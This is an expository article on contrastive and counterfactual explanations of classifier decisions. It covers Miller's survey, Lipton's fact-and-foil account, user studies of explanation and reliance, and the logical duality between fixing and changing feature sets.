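# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations of Classifier Decisions, and Whether They Help People Understand

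## Classifiers, explanations and the question "why this label?"

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, loan applications into approve and refuse, or photographs into species. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the learned rule is often too complicated for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to explain the outputs of such programs to people. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations, two kinds they have proposed, both compare the label the classifier gave with a label it could have given.

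*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, gives the example of a hypothetical program that sorts images of arthropods by their legs, eyes and wings. A user asks the program why it labelled an image "spider" instead of "beetle". The question includes the label the user expected, "beetle". Most of the methods and experiments below concern whether an explanation should take that expectation into account.

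### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, the input features. In Miller's example, the features are things a person can count. A spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, and a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings. For a photograph, the raw features are the brightness values of the pixels. Farhadi and Pratt (2025), in a University of Washington lecture, use a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 input numbers. Their classifier outputs ten class scores, one for each of ten classes, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

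Suppose a toy classifier labels animals as spiders or beetles using two features, the number of legs and the number of wings. The spider score is legs minus wings, and the beetle score is 7 plus wings. A typical spider scores 8 for "spider" and 7 for "beetle", while a typical beetle scores 4 for "spider" and 9 for "beetle". The scores tie wherever the number of legs equals 7 plus twice the number of wings. These ties form the decision boundary, which is a straight line on a chart of legs against wings. Inputs on one side are labeled "spider" and inputs on the other side "beetle". A classifier with thousands of features has a boundary in thousands of dimensions, and it may curve.

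Suppose the beetle in the entomologist's photograph has its wing cases shut, so the program finds no wings, and its two antennae lie beside its front legs, so the program counts eight legs. "Spider" scores 8 and "beetle" scores 7, so the program labels the photograph "spider". If the program had correctly counted six legs, "spider" would have scored 6 and "beetle" 7, and the label would have been "beetle".

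A real image classifier is usually a neural network, which passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums before it produces the scores. None of those layers necessarily counts legs. The number of classes can also be very large. iNaturalist is a website where people share and identify wildlife sightings. Its *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) reports that the site's image classifier covered 112,613 taxa, mostly species, so a user who disputes one label might have expected any of the 112,612 others.

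For some programs, the computation itself can answer a question like the entomologist's. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, and a doctor could read those rules. An engineer could also print every weight and intermediate sum of a neural network, and the printout would be a complete and correct account of how the scores arose. But the entomologist couldn't use it, because the sums aren't expressed in terms of legs or wings and the printout doesn't single out "beetle" from the other classes. Miller adds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and pick out one or two causes as the explanation.

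Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants rated a display of a model's architecture as hard to understand and not detailed enough, although it contained more information about the model than the other displays. They also rated counterfactual explanations poorly for both clarity and detail, and preferred displays of feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary. So the usual claim that counterfactual explanations are easy for people to understand needs testing.

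### One-sided, contrastive and counterfactual answers

The most common answer to "why this label?" is a feature attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the classifier's output. In the toy classifier, the eight legs contribute 8 points to the spider score and the wings contribute nothing. A neural network's output is harder to divide among its input features, so researchers estimate the contributions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of methods, one of which removes, hides or replaces part of the input and measures how the output changes. For images, the attributions are normally shown as a heat map (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay in which warmer regions mattered more.

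*RISE* (2018) presents a method of this kind that runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random parts hidden. It rates a pixel as important for a class if the class's score tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. The method needs no access to the network's weights and produces a separate heat map for each class. For one photograph of two birds, the network scored "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%, and RISE produced a map for each.

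A heat map for "spider" is a one-sided explanation because it supports the label given without comparing it with another. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call such explanations "unilateral" and regard them as the default in current decision-support systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates their weakness with two heat maps of the same photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Both show which pixels influenced a score, but neither shows what about those pixels favoured the husky. Similarly, if a heat map highlighted the head and legs of the entomologist's beetle, she would see six legs and two antennae there, with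 no hint that the program had counted eight legs.

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "why spider rather than beetle?" by citing what differs between the two. The label the program gave, "spider", is called the fact, and the label the person expected, "beetle", is called the foil. In this case, the explanation would be that the program found eight legs, which spiders have, whereas beetles have six. A counterfactual explanation states or shows how the input could change so that the label changes. For example, if there had been six legs instead of eight, the program would have answered "beetle".

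Buçinca and colleagues criticize researchers for often conflating contrastive and counterfactual explanations, but concede that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. In the toy classifier, both explanations rely on the leg count. If we add the class "fly", the two explanations differ. A change to the photograph that turned the label from "spider" to "fly" would be a good counterfactual explanation, but it would not help someone who wanted to know why the label was "spider" rather than "beetle".

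### Four meanings of "understanding"

Whether any of these explanations helps people understand depends on what the experimenter measures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, lists task performance, the ability to judge when to trust the system, and self-reported understanding and trust. It also notes that results are often inconsistent across user studies. This may be partly because researchers use "understanding" to mean at least four things that a person can have separately.

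The easiest outcome to measure is whether people rate an explanation as clear or helpful. In the survey for *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. Such ratings record readers' impressions of an explanation. Sun points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still misdescribe how the model reached its output. Some experimenters therefore pair the ratings with a test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, scored participants on six factual questions about the system and separately measured how well they believed they understood it.

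In a stricter test, people predict what label the classifier will give to a new input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. The researchers shifted the heat map away from the stretch by different amounts for different groups. In the group with the worst maps, which overlapped the right stretch by only 55%, participants predicted 52.5% of the labels correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, 37% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

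Task learning is improvement in a person's unaided performance, and concerns the subject matter more than the machine. For the entomologist's students, it would mean getting better at telling spiders from beetles without the program. Buçinca and colleagues chose task learning as their main outcome because they worry that people who rely on AI support lose skills or never acquire them.

The last meaning concerns reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis warn that a high rate of agreement with the system is not enough to show good reliance. Someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is right nine times in ten will do well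 on average without using any judgement. Trust ratings are not enough either, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

The beetle photograph shows how a person can gain one of these without another. Suppose the entomologist learns that the program mistakes antennae for legs when they lie close together. She can now predict that the next beetle in that pose will be labelled "spider", and she will know to overrule the label, but she has learned nothing about beetles, which she could already recognise. Suppose a beginner is instead given the contrastive explanation that the program found eight legs and beetles have six. He may find it very clear, and he learns a correct rule for telling beetles from spiders, but he also accepts a wrong label if he does not count the legs himself.

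*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. They had advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four meals it treated as similar. Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more. But they relied too much on its wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. In a separate experiment, 183 people only had to predict the AI's answer, and they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Which explanation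 seemed better therefore depended on whether the experimenters measured preference, prediction or overreliance.

### Control groups, significance and effect size

To find out whether an explanation caused an improvement, experimenters need a control group that does the same task without the explanation. Assigning people to groups at random makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in other ways. The choice of control group can greatly change how large the explanation's effect appears. In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave 46% correct answers with no AI, 68% with the AI's recommendation alone, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Without the group that got only the recommendation, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points, when they added 6 and the recommendation added the other 22.

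*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used the simplest design, in which half of the participants saw heat maps with the example images and half did not. Participants generally performed poorly even with the maps. The curve experiment of Baer and colleagues had no group without a heat map, so it can compare good maps with bad ones but can't show whether a bad map is better or worse than no map.

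Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so researchers ask whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. Baer and colleagues found that participants with fully correct heat maps predicted 69.0% of the labels, compared with 54.4% for those whose maps were 70% correct. The p-value was .00012, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

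A result that misses the threshold is harder to interpret. Participants with 85% correct maps scored 6.6 points below those with fully correct ones, with a p-value of .059. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues therefore called the comparison inconclusive, which does not mean that the maps were equally good. The gap between the 70% and 55% maps was only 1.9 points, and a further test ruled out a loss of 10 points or more, which is evidence that this difference is small.

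Significance depends heavily on the number of participants, and with enough of them a trivial difference becomes significant. An effect size measures how large the difference is. Cohen's d, the most common one for two groups, divides the difference between their averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

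The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. For the fully correct and the 70% correct maps it is about 19.2 points, so d is 14.6 / 19.2, or 0.76. For the inconclusive comparison, d is 0.31. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Because d is calculated from averages, it can obscure differences between individuals, as averages do. Of the 51 participants with fully correct maps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the pattern that determined the AI's labels.

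## What a contrastive question asks: fact, foil and difference

In the entomologist's question, "why spider rather than beetle?", spider is the fact and beetle is the foil. Miller took these terms from philosophy, where Peter Lipton used "fact" for an event that happened and "foil" for one that did not (*Contrastive Explanation*, 1990). People often leave the foil unsaid because a listener can guess it from the context or the tone of voice.

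### One event, several foils

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen used the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" to show how much the right answer depends on the unstated alternative. Someone who stresses "apple" may want to know why Adam did not choose another fruit. Someone who stresses "eat" may want to know why he did not hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about eating but not the one about the apple, since any fruit in the garden would have fed him.

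Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast-class. He credited the point to Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling, and before them to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974. Garfinkel called a specific foil a "limited negation". For example, Adam could have failed to eat the apple in countless ways, and a foil is one of them.

This leaves open what makes an answer good. Hansson proposed that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the average alternative. Van Fraassen objected that nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by Hansson's rule "he took vitamin C" would explain why a patient recovered rather than staying ill, even if the vitamin did nothing. The same mistake is possible with a classifier. Nearly every photograph that contains a web may get the label "spider", but if the classifier ignores the background, the web does not explain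 the label.

Lipton avoids this problem by requiring an explanation of an event to give information about what caused it. The speed at which a star moves away from us explains the red-shift of its light. Astronomers use the red-shift as evidence of the speed, but the red-shift does not explain the speed because it does not cause it.

### Lipton's difference condition

Let P be the fact and Q the foil. Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, where not-Q means only that the foil did not happen. In other words, the explanation has to name something that helped cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to not-Q.

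In Lipton's standard example, the question is why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, a paralysis that sometimes follows untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the difference, because his syphilis caused his paresis and there is no corresponding event in Jones's history. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he got paresis and Jones did not.

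Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, defends this account against two others. The first explains the fact by itself and then adds that the fact ruled out the foil. That cannot be right for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The second, from David Lewis's *Causal Explanation*, cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would have helped cause the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it plainly would not explain the choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, would also have happened.

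Miller discusses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Suppose that Elizabeth was hot, and take several foils in turn.

- **Michael opening the door.** "She was hot" passes Lipton's test if Michael was comfortable. If he was just as hot, we need another difference, perhaps that she was sitting closer to the door.
- **Opening the window.** "She was hot" fails, because the heat was an equally good reason to open the window. It would be better to say that the door was unlocked and the window was painted shut.
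- **Turning on the air conditioning.** "She was hot" fails for the same reason, as Miller points out. A broken air conditioner might be the explanation.
- **Leaving the door closed.** Miller accepts "she was hot" as a good answer, and most people would agree, but it is hard to see how it passes the test.

Lipton admits that his account has a gap in cases like the closed door, where there is only one history to look at. Elizabeth's opening the door and the door's not staying closed are the same event, so a cause of one cannot be missing from the history of the other. Similarly, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature did not rise. He suggests, without working out the details, filling the gap by asking how the past would have been different if the fact had not happened. If Elizabeth had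 left the door closed, it would probably have been because she was not hot.

The entomologist's question has the same form. She asks about one photograph, which got one label, so answering her requires comparing the photograph with an imagined case or with another photograph.

### Two things called "counterfactual"

Writers on explanation use the word "counterfactual" for two different things. One is the imagined absence of a cause. Many philosophers define causes in these terms, so that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that suggests people think this way. Participants watched two balls collide and judged whether one of them would have gone through a gate without the collision. An eye tracker showed their gaze following the path that ball would have taken.

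Other writers use "counterfactual" for the foil, which is an imagined outcome. Miller distinguishes the two, using "counterfactual" only for the case without the cause. In the example of the entomologist's photograph, the cause is the program's count of eight legs, the counterfactual is a count of six, and the foil is the label "beetle".

Answering a contrastive question means finding which features made the difference between two given labels, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with a change to the input.

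### Questions about one case and about two

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber divide explanatory questions into four types, which Miller describes in his survey. This table illustrates them with examples about the arthropod program.

| Type | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why did the program label this photograph "spider"? |
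| P-contrast | Why does a have P, rather than Q? | Why did it label this photograph "spider" rather than "beetle"? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did it label this photograph "spider" and that one "beetle"? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why did it label this photograph "spider" today and "beetle" last month? |

In a P-contrast the foil is hypothetical, because the program never labeled this photograph "beetle". In an O-contrast or a T-contrast, the fact and the foil both happened.

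Miller later built this distinction into a formal definition using structural causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause. Informally, a set of variable values caused an event if the values and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred had those variables taken certain other values, and no value in the set is superfluous. Miller's contrastive version pairs the actual value of a variable, which helped cause the fact, with a different value of the same variable, which helps cause the foil. In the toy classifier, the pair is eight legs and six legs. If the foil is hypothetical, the six legs belong to an imagined version of the photograph. If there is a second actual case, the program counted the six legs in the other photograph.

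Lipton thinks that when people ask why Smith fell ill and Jones did not, they usually care only about Smith. They would like to compare Smith with a version of himself who did not fall ill, but they can't observe that version, so they use Jones instead. With a classifier, we often don't need a substitute. An engineer can change the leg count, leave everything else as it was and run the program again, which is the experiment Lipton says we would perform on Smith if we could.

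A second case is still useful for making a vague question precise. Lipton's example is a famine in India. If the famine had not happened, there might have been no drought, or the government might have stored enough food. We can't say which until we know what to hold fixed. If we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, when food reserves were just as low, the answer is the drought. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, the answer is the lack of reserves. The comparison holds fixed whatever the two cases share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. Similarly, if the entomologist compares her photograph with another that has the same lighting and background, she rules out lighting and background as answers.

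Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most of those Miller cites think so, but Van Bouwel and Weber do not. In their view, a person who asks a plain-fact question is usually curious about how something came about and wants an unbroken chain of causes. Contrastive questions tend to come from surprise. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, give the example of John, who stole a bike. We can ask simply why he stole it, why he stole a bike rather than something else, or why he stole something rather than nothing. If Peter has stolen a CD player, we can also ask why both of them stole something. An answer would cite something the two thefts have in common, so it would not be a contrastive explanation.

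Yafeng Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, argues that the disagreement is only about language. It makes a practical difference only when the entomologist asks "why spider?" without adding "rather than beetle". A program could treat this as "why spider rather than not spider?", but as Miller reports, Lipton showed that a full answer to that question would have to list all the causes of the label, so treating the question as contrastive would not shorten the answer.

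### How much a foil shortens the answer

Miller's hypothetical program uses a simple table of four kinds of arthropod.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program correctly labels a photograph "beetle". A complete answer to "why beetle?" would cover all five features. An answer to "why beetle rather than fly?" needs only one, because a beetle differs from a fly only in its number of eyes. A beetle differs from a bee in three features: the stinger, the number of eyes and the number of wings. It differs from a spider in four, all except the stinger.

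The foil therefore shortens the answer most when it is close to the fact. Using "fly" as the foil cuts the answer from five features to one, while "spider" cuts it only to four. This fits Lipton's remark, quoted by Miller, that a contrastive question is sensible only when the fact and the foil have largely similar histories. When they have little in common, there are so many differences that we do not know where to start.

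An explainer can still give a short answer about a distant foil by choosing among the differences. In Miller's imagined dialogue, the program answers "why spider rather than beetle?" by mentioning only the legs. It could just as well have mentioned the wings, the number of eyes or the kind of eyes. The difference condition does not determine which difference to mention, and Lipton lists this as one of the questions a fuller account would have to answer. The choice is even harder when some differences favour the fact and others favour the foil.

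One way to choose is to consider what the questioner wants the answer for. Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson in which four people explain a death in a road accident, each holding fixed something that another would change. A doctor attributes the death to haemorrhage, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the corner.

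Weber and Van Bouwel distinguish two kinds of foil. A questioner who expected the foil wants to know which cause she overlooked, while one who would have preferred it wants a cause that somebody can change. They imagine two neighbouring cities that usually have cholera outbreaks together after heavy rain. One year only one city does, because the other has finished building sewers. The missing sewers are a useful explanation for the city with cholera, since it can build them too. By the same reasoning, a refused loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved would find a difference in savings more useful than a difference in age, even if both affected the decision.

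A foil can make an explanation more useful as well as shorter. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete explanation, with every law and condition that produced the smoke. Many of those conditions also make the car run, so removing one at random might stop the engine. If he asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the explanation leaves out the causes shared by both cases.

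However, Miller's table describes animals, and the entomologist is asking about a program. A difference between beetles and flies explains a label only if the program uses it. The toy classifier from earlier uses only legs and wings, which are the same for a beetle and a fly, so it would give both the same scores. Explaining one of its labels by the number of eyes would be wrong, even though the animals do differ in that way. To explain the label, we have to look at how the classifier computes its scores.

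### Subtracting one class score from another

The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier, which has a weight for every combination of class and feature. To get the score for a class, it multiplies each feature value by that class's weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The fact beats the foil by the difference between their scores, and each feature is responsible for a part of that difference:

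contribution to fact over foil = (fact weight − foil weight) × feature value

The difference between the two constants makes up the rest.

Suppose a linear classifier labels an insect "beetle" and the foil is "fly". The classifier uses three features, all present with the value 1, and its constants are zero.

| Feature | Weight for "beetle" (fact) | Weight for "fly" (foil) | Contribution to fact over foil |
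|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard wing cases | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Large eyes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A feature attribution for "beetle" alone would rank the six legs first, with 3 of the 6 points. In the contrast with "fly", the legs make no difference because they add just as much to the fly score, and the wing cases become the main reason for the label. The large eyes count for "beetle" when it is scored alone but against it in the contrast, because they add one point to the beetle score and two to the fly score.

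The attribution for "beetle" alone can also depend on a number that has no effect on any decision. Suppose an engineer adds 10 to the weight for six legs in every class. Every score for a six-legged animal goes up by 10, so no label changes. But the legs now contribute 13 points to "beetle" instead of 3 and look far more important, although their contribution to "beetle" over "fly" is still zero.

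We can also subtract the class scores of a neural network, although each pixel's share of the difference is then only an estimate.

Even for a linear classifier, the formula can miss something important. In the toy classifier, the difference between the two scores is

spider score − beetle score = legs − 2 × wings − 7

In the misread photograph, the program counted eight legs and no wings, so "spider" won by 8 − 0 − 7 = 1 point. The absence of wings mattered, even though multiplying their weight by zero gives them a contribution of zero. If the program had found two wings, the difference would have been 8 − 4 − 7 = −3, and the label would have been "beetle".

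We can correct this by comparing the photograph with a second actual case, such as a typical beetle with six legs and two wings. We multiply each weight by the difference between the two feature values instead of by the feature value itself. The legs then contribute 1 × (8 − 6) = 2 points and the wings contribute −2 × (0 − 2) = 4 points. These add up to the 6-point gap between the photograph, where "spider" leads by 1, and the typical beetle, where it trails by 5. By this calculation, the missing wings mattered twice as much as the extra legs. The entomologist would get an explanation only about the legs if the program measured each feature from zero, but mostly about the wings if it measured from a typical beetle.

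## Miller's argument for contrastive explanation, premise by premise

A program can subtract one class score from another, but that alone is no reason to show anyone the result. The reasons that AI researchers usually cite come from Miller, whose survey first circulated in 2017 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. He drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reported four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know:

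- People explain an event by contrast with a foil.
- They select one or two causes from many, and cognitive biases influence the selection.
- They want causes more than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%.
- Explaining is a social exchange, in which the explainer allows for what the listener already believes.

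Miller was reacting to AI researchers' habit of relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed the reading list for a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 on-topic papers, one based its method on research into how people explain things, and four tested their explanations on people.

Miller does not set out his case for contrast as a formal argument, but it has roughly four premises:

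1. People's why-questions are contrastive.
2. A contrastive answer is smaller than a complete one, so it is easier to give and to grasp.
3. The foil shows what the questioner does not understand.
4. An AI system can learn the foil from the questioner or infer it.

He concludes that AI systems should explain their decisions contrastively.

### Do people ask contrastive questions?

Miller states the first premise strongly, writing that people request "only contrastive explanations". The experiments he relies on support something weaker.

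Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, studied how people explain an event when they know how others behave and how the same person behaves elsewhere. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, describes two of these events. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost all his partners, and he has nearly always tripped over Linda in the past. In the other, Sally buys something in a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something in almost every supermarket, and she has nearly always bought something in this one.

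The pattern of information is the same, but participants explained the events differently. They attributed the fall to something special about Ralph and about Linda, but found nothing special about Sally or the supermarket. Hilton and Slugoski argue that people compare an event with the normal case and cite whatever was abnormal. For example, most shoppers buy something, but most dancers do not keep tripping over each other.

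However, the participants never named a foil. The researchers inferred one from their answers. Hilton also describes the participants as using what they knew about dancing and shopping to fill in a missing fact (how other people get on with other partners or in other shops), then weighing all the facts much as a statistician would. That is still a comparison, but with a whole set of cases instead of a single foil.

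A 1989 experiment by Ann McGill, which Hilton also describes, shows the effect of the foil more directly. People tend to explain their own choice to study chemistry by mentioning something about chemistry, but explain a roommate's choice by mentioning something about the roommate. This difference shrank greatly when McGill added "in particular" to the question, as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" The choice was the same, but the new wording compared the student with other people instead of comparing chemistry with other subjects.

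McGill and Jill Klein (1993) then found a limit to contrastive thinking. In two experiments, people tended to compare an event with contrasting cases when nobody had suggested a cause. When asked to assess a suspected cause, they were more inclined to ask whether the event would have happened without it. So an entomologist with no idea why the program answered "spider" may want a comparison with beetles. If she already suspects the antennae, she may prefer to know whether the label would change without them, which calls for a counterfactual explanation.

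The experiment closest to classification is one by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller summarises. Some participants described particular robots, and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. This is good evidence that people explain category membership by contrast, but the experiment did not test what a listener would have learned from the explanations.

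Miller's evidence about computer users comes from Lim and Dey, who studied applications that respond to their surroundings and found that users often asked "Why not ...?" This doesn't show that every question is contrastive, and all these experiments are compatible with Van Bouwel and Weber's curious questioner, who has no alternative in mind. Miller's argument can survive this objection, because contrastive explanations are worth offering if users often ask contrastive questions. But a program that treats every "why?" as contrastive will sometimes answer a different question from the one the user asked.

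### Is the contrastive answer smaller?

Miller takes the second premise from Lipton and adds that it holds for computer programs as well as people. It held in Miller's table of arthropods, at least when the foil was close to the fact. To find out whether it holds for classifiers in general, we need exact definitions of the two answers.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation for a classifier's decision. Let v be the input and κ(v) the label the classifier gives it. The first kind lists features whose values in v guarantee the label κ(v), whatever values the other features take. We can call this list a fixing set. The second kind, which we can call a changing set, lists features that could alter the label if they changed while the rest stayed the same.

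X guarantees the label if κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X.

Y can alter the label if κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some input x that agrees with v on all the features outside Y.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature from either set would stop it from working. Ignatiev and colleagues call a changing set a "contrastive explanation", although it is closer to a counterfactual explanation because it identifies what to change.

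Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip a piece of writing. Its rules amount to "read" if the piece is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a piece that meets all three conditions, the fixing sets are {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. (Ignatiev and colleagues list only the first, but their rules also predict "read" for anything short by a known author.) The changing sets are {short} and {new thread, known author}, because making the piece long changes the prediction, and so does changing both the thread and the author.

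Each fixing set here shares at least one feature with each changing set, as it must. If a set X does not guarantee the label, then changing features outside X can alter the label, so some changing set lies entirely outside X. Conversely, if a changing set lies entirely outside X, then X cannot guarantee the label. A set therefore guarantees the label exactly when it contains at least one feature from every changing set. By the same reasoning, changing the features in a set can alter the label exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every fixing set. Ignatiev and colleagues call this relationship a duality, and anyone who has all the sets of one kind can use it to work out all the sets of the other.

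The duality also shows that neither kind of answer is always shorter. In this table, a, b and c are all true of the input.

| Rule for the label | Fixing sets | Changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| a and (b or c) | {a, b}, {a, c} | {a}, {b, c} |
| a and b and c | {a, b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| a or b or c | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b, c} |

The second rule fits Miller's premise. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) gives an example of this kind, in which the label is guaranteed only if all three features stay fixed, so changing any one of them could change the label.

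The third rule is the opposite case. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has large debts, no job or a recent default, and an applicant has all three. Any one of them fully accounts for the refusal. But an applicant who asks "why refused rather than approved?" in order to get approved needs the longer answer that lists all three, because fixing only one or two would still lead to a refusal.

How often each case arises depends on the classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every set of both kinds for classifiers trained on six public datasets. Depending on the dataset, changing sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features and fixing sets averaged 1.9 to 7.5. Many changing sets had only one feature, so the answer about change was usually shorter. But there were more changing sets to choose from. A decision in the German credit dataset had an average of 67 changing sets and 59 fixing sets, and the duality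 does not determine which changing set an explainer should mention.

Naming a foil does not shorten these answers. The duality applies to the question "why this label rather than any other?", and Ignatiev and colleagues use a separate procedure for a particular foil. It starts with the label set to the foil and all the features free to vary, then restores the features to their actual values one by one, whenever the foil label remains possible. The features that cannot be restored form the answer. Any change that turns "spider" into "beetle" also turns "spider" into something else, so the smallest set of features that can change the label to "beetle" is at least as large as the smallest set that can change it to some label other than "spider".

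A changing set also lacks something Lipton's difference condition requires, a separate account of what would have caused the foil. Miller complains that most AI researchers who consider contrastive questions do not look for the difference between the two cases. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, come closer to what he wants. They define several versions of "Why P but not Q?" in propositional logic, compute causes for both P and Q, and compare them.

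### Is it easier to give and to grasp?

Computers do tend to find the answer about change more easily. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that computing one changing set takes fewer calls to the logic solver than computing one fixing set, although listing all the changing sets can take longer because there are so many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves a stronger result for decision trees, which reach a label through a series of questions about the features. A program can find all the changing sets in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree, but the same is not true of fixing sets.

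Contrastive questions can also shorten explanations of goal-driven programs. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a kitchen and needs a staff card to get in. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" includes only two of these parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers using its own.

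Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees of goals and actions. Once full answers had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. His method removes the parts of the full answer that do not bear on the foil, so the contrastive answers were bound to be shorter, but the experiment shows that they are much shorter for complicated agents.

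It is harder to show that people understand a shorter answer better. Miller cites experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant details about him made the predictions less extreme, as if the details had diluted the useful fact. This supports leaving irrelevant details out of an explanation.

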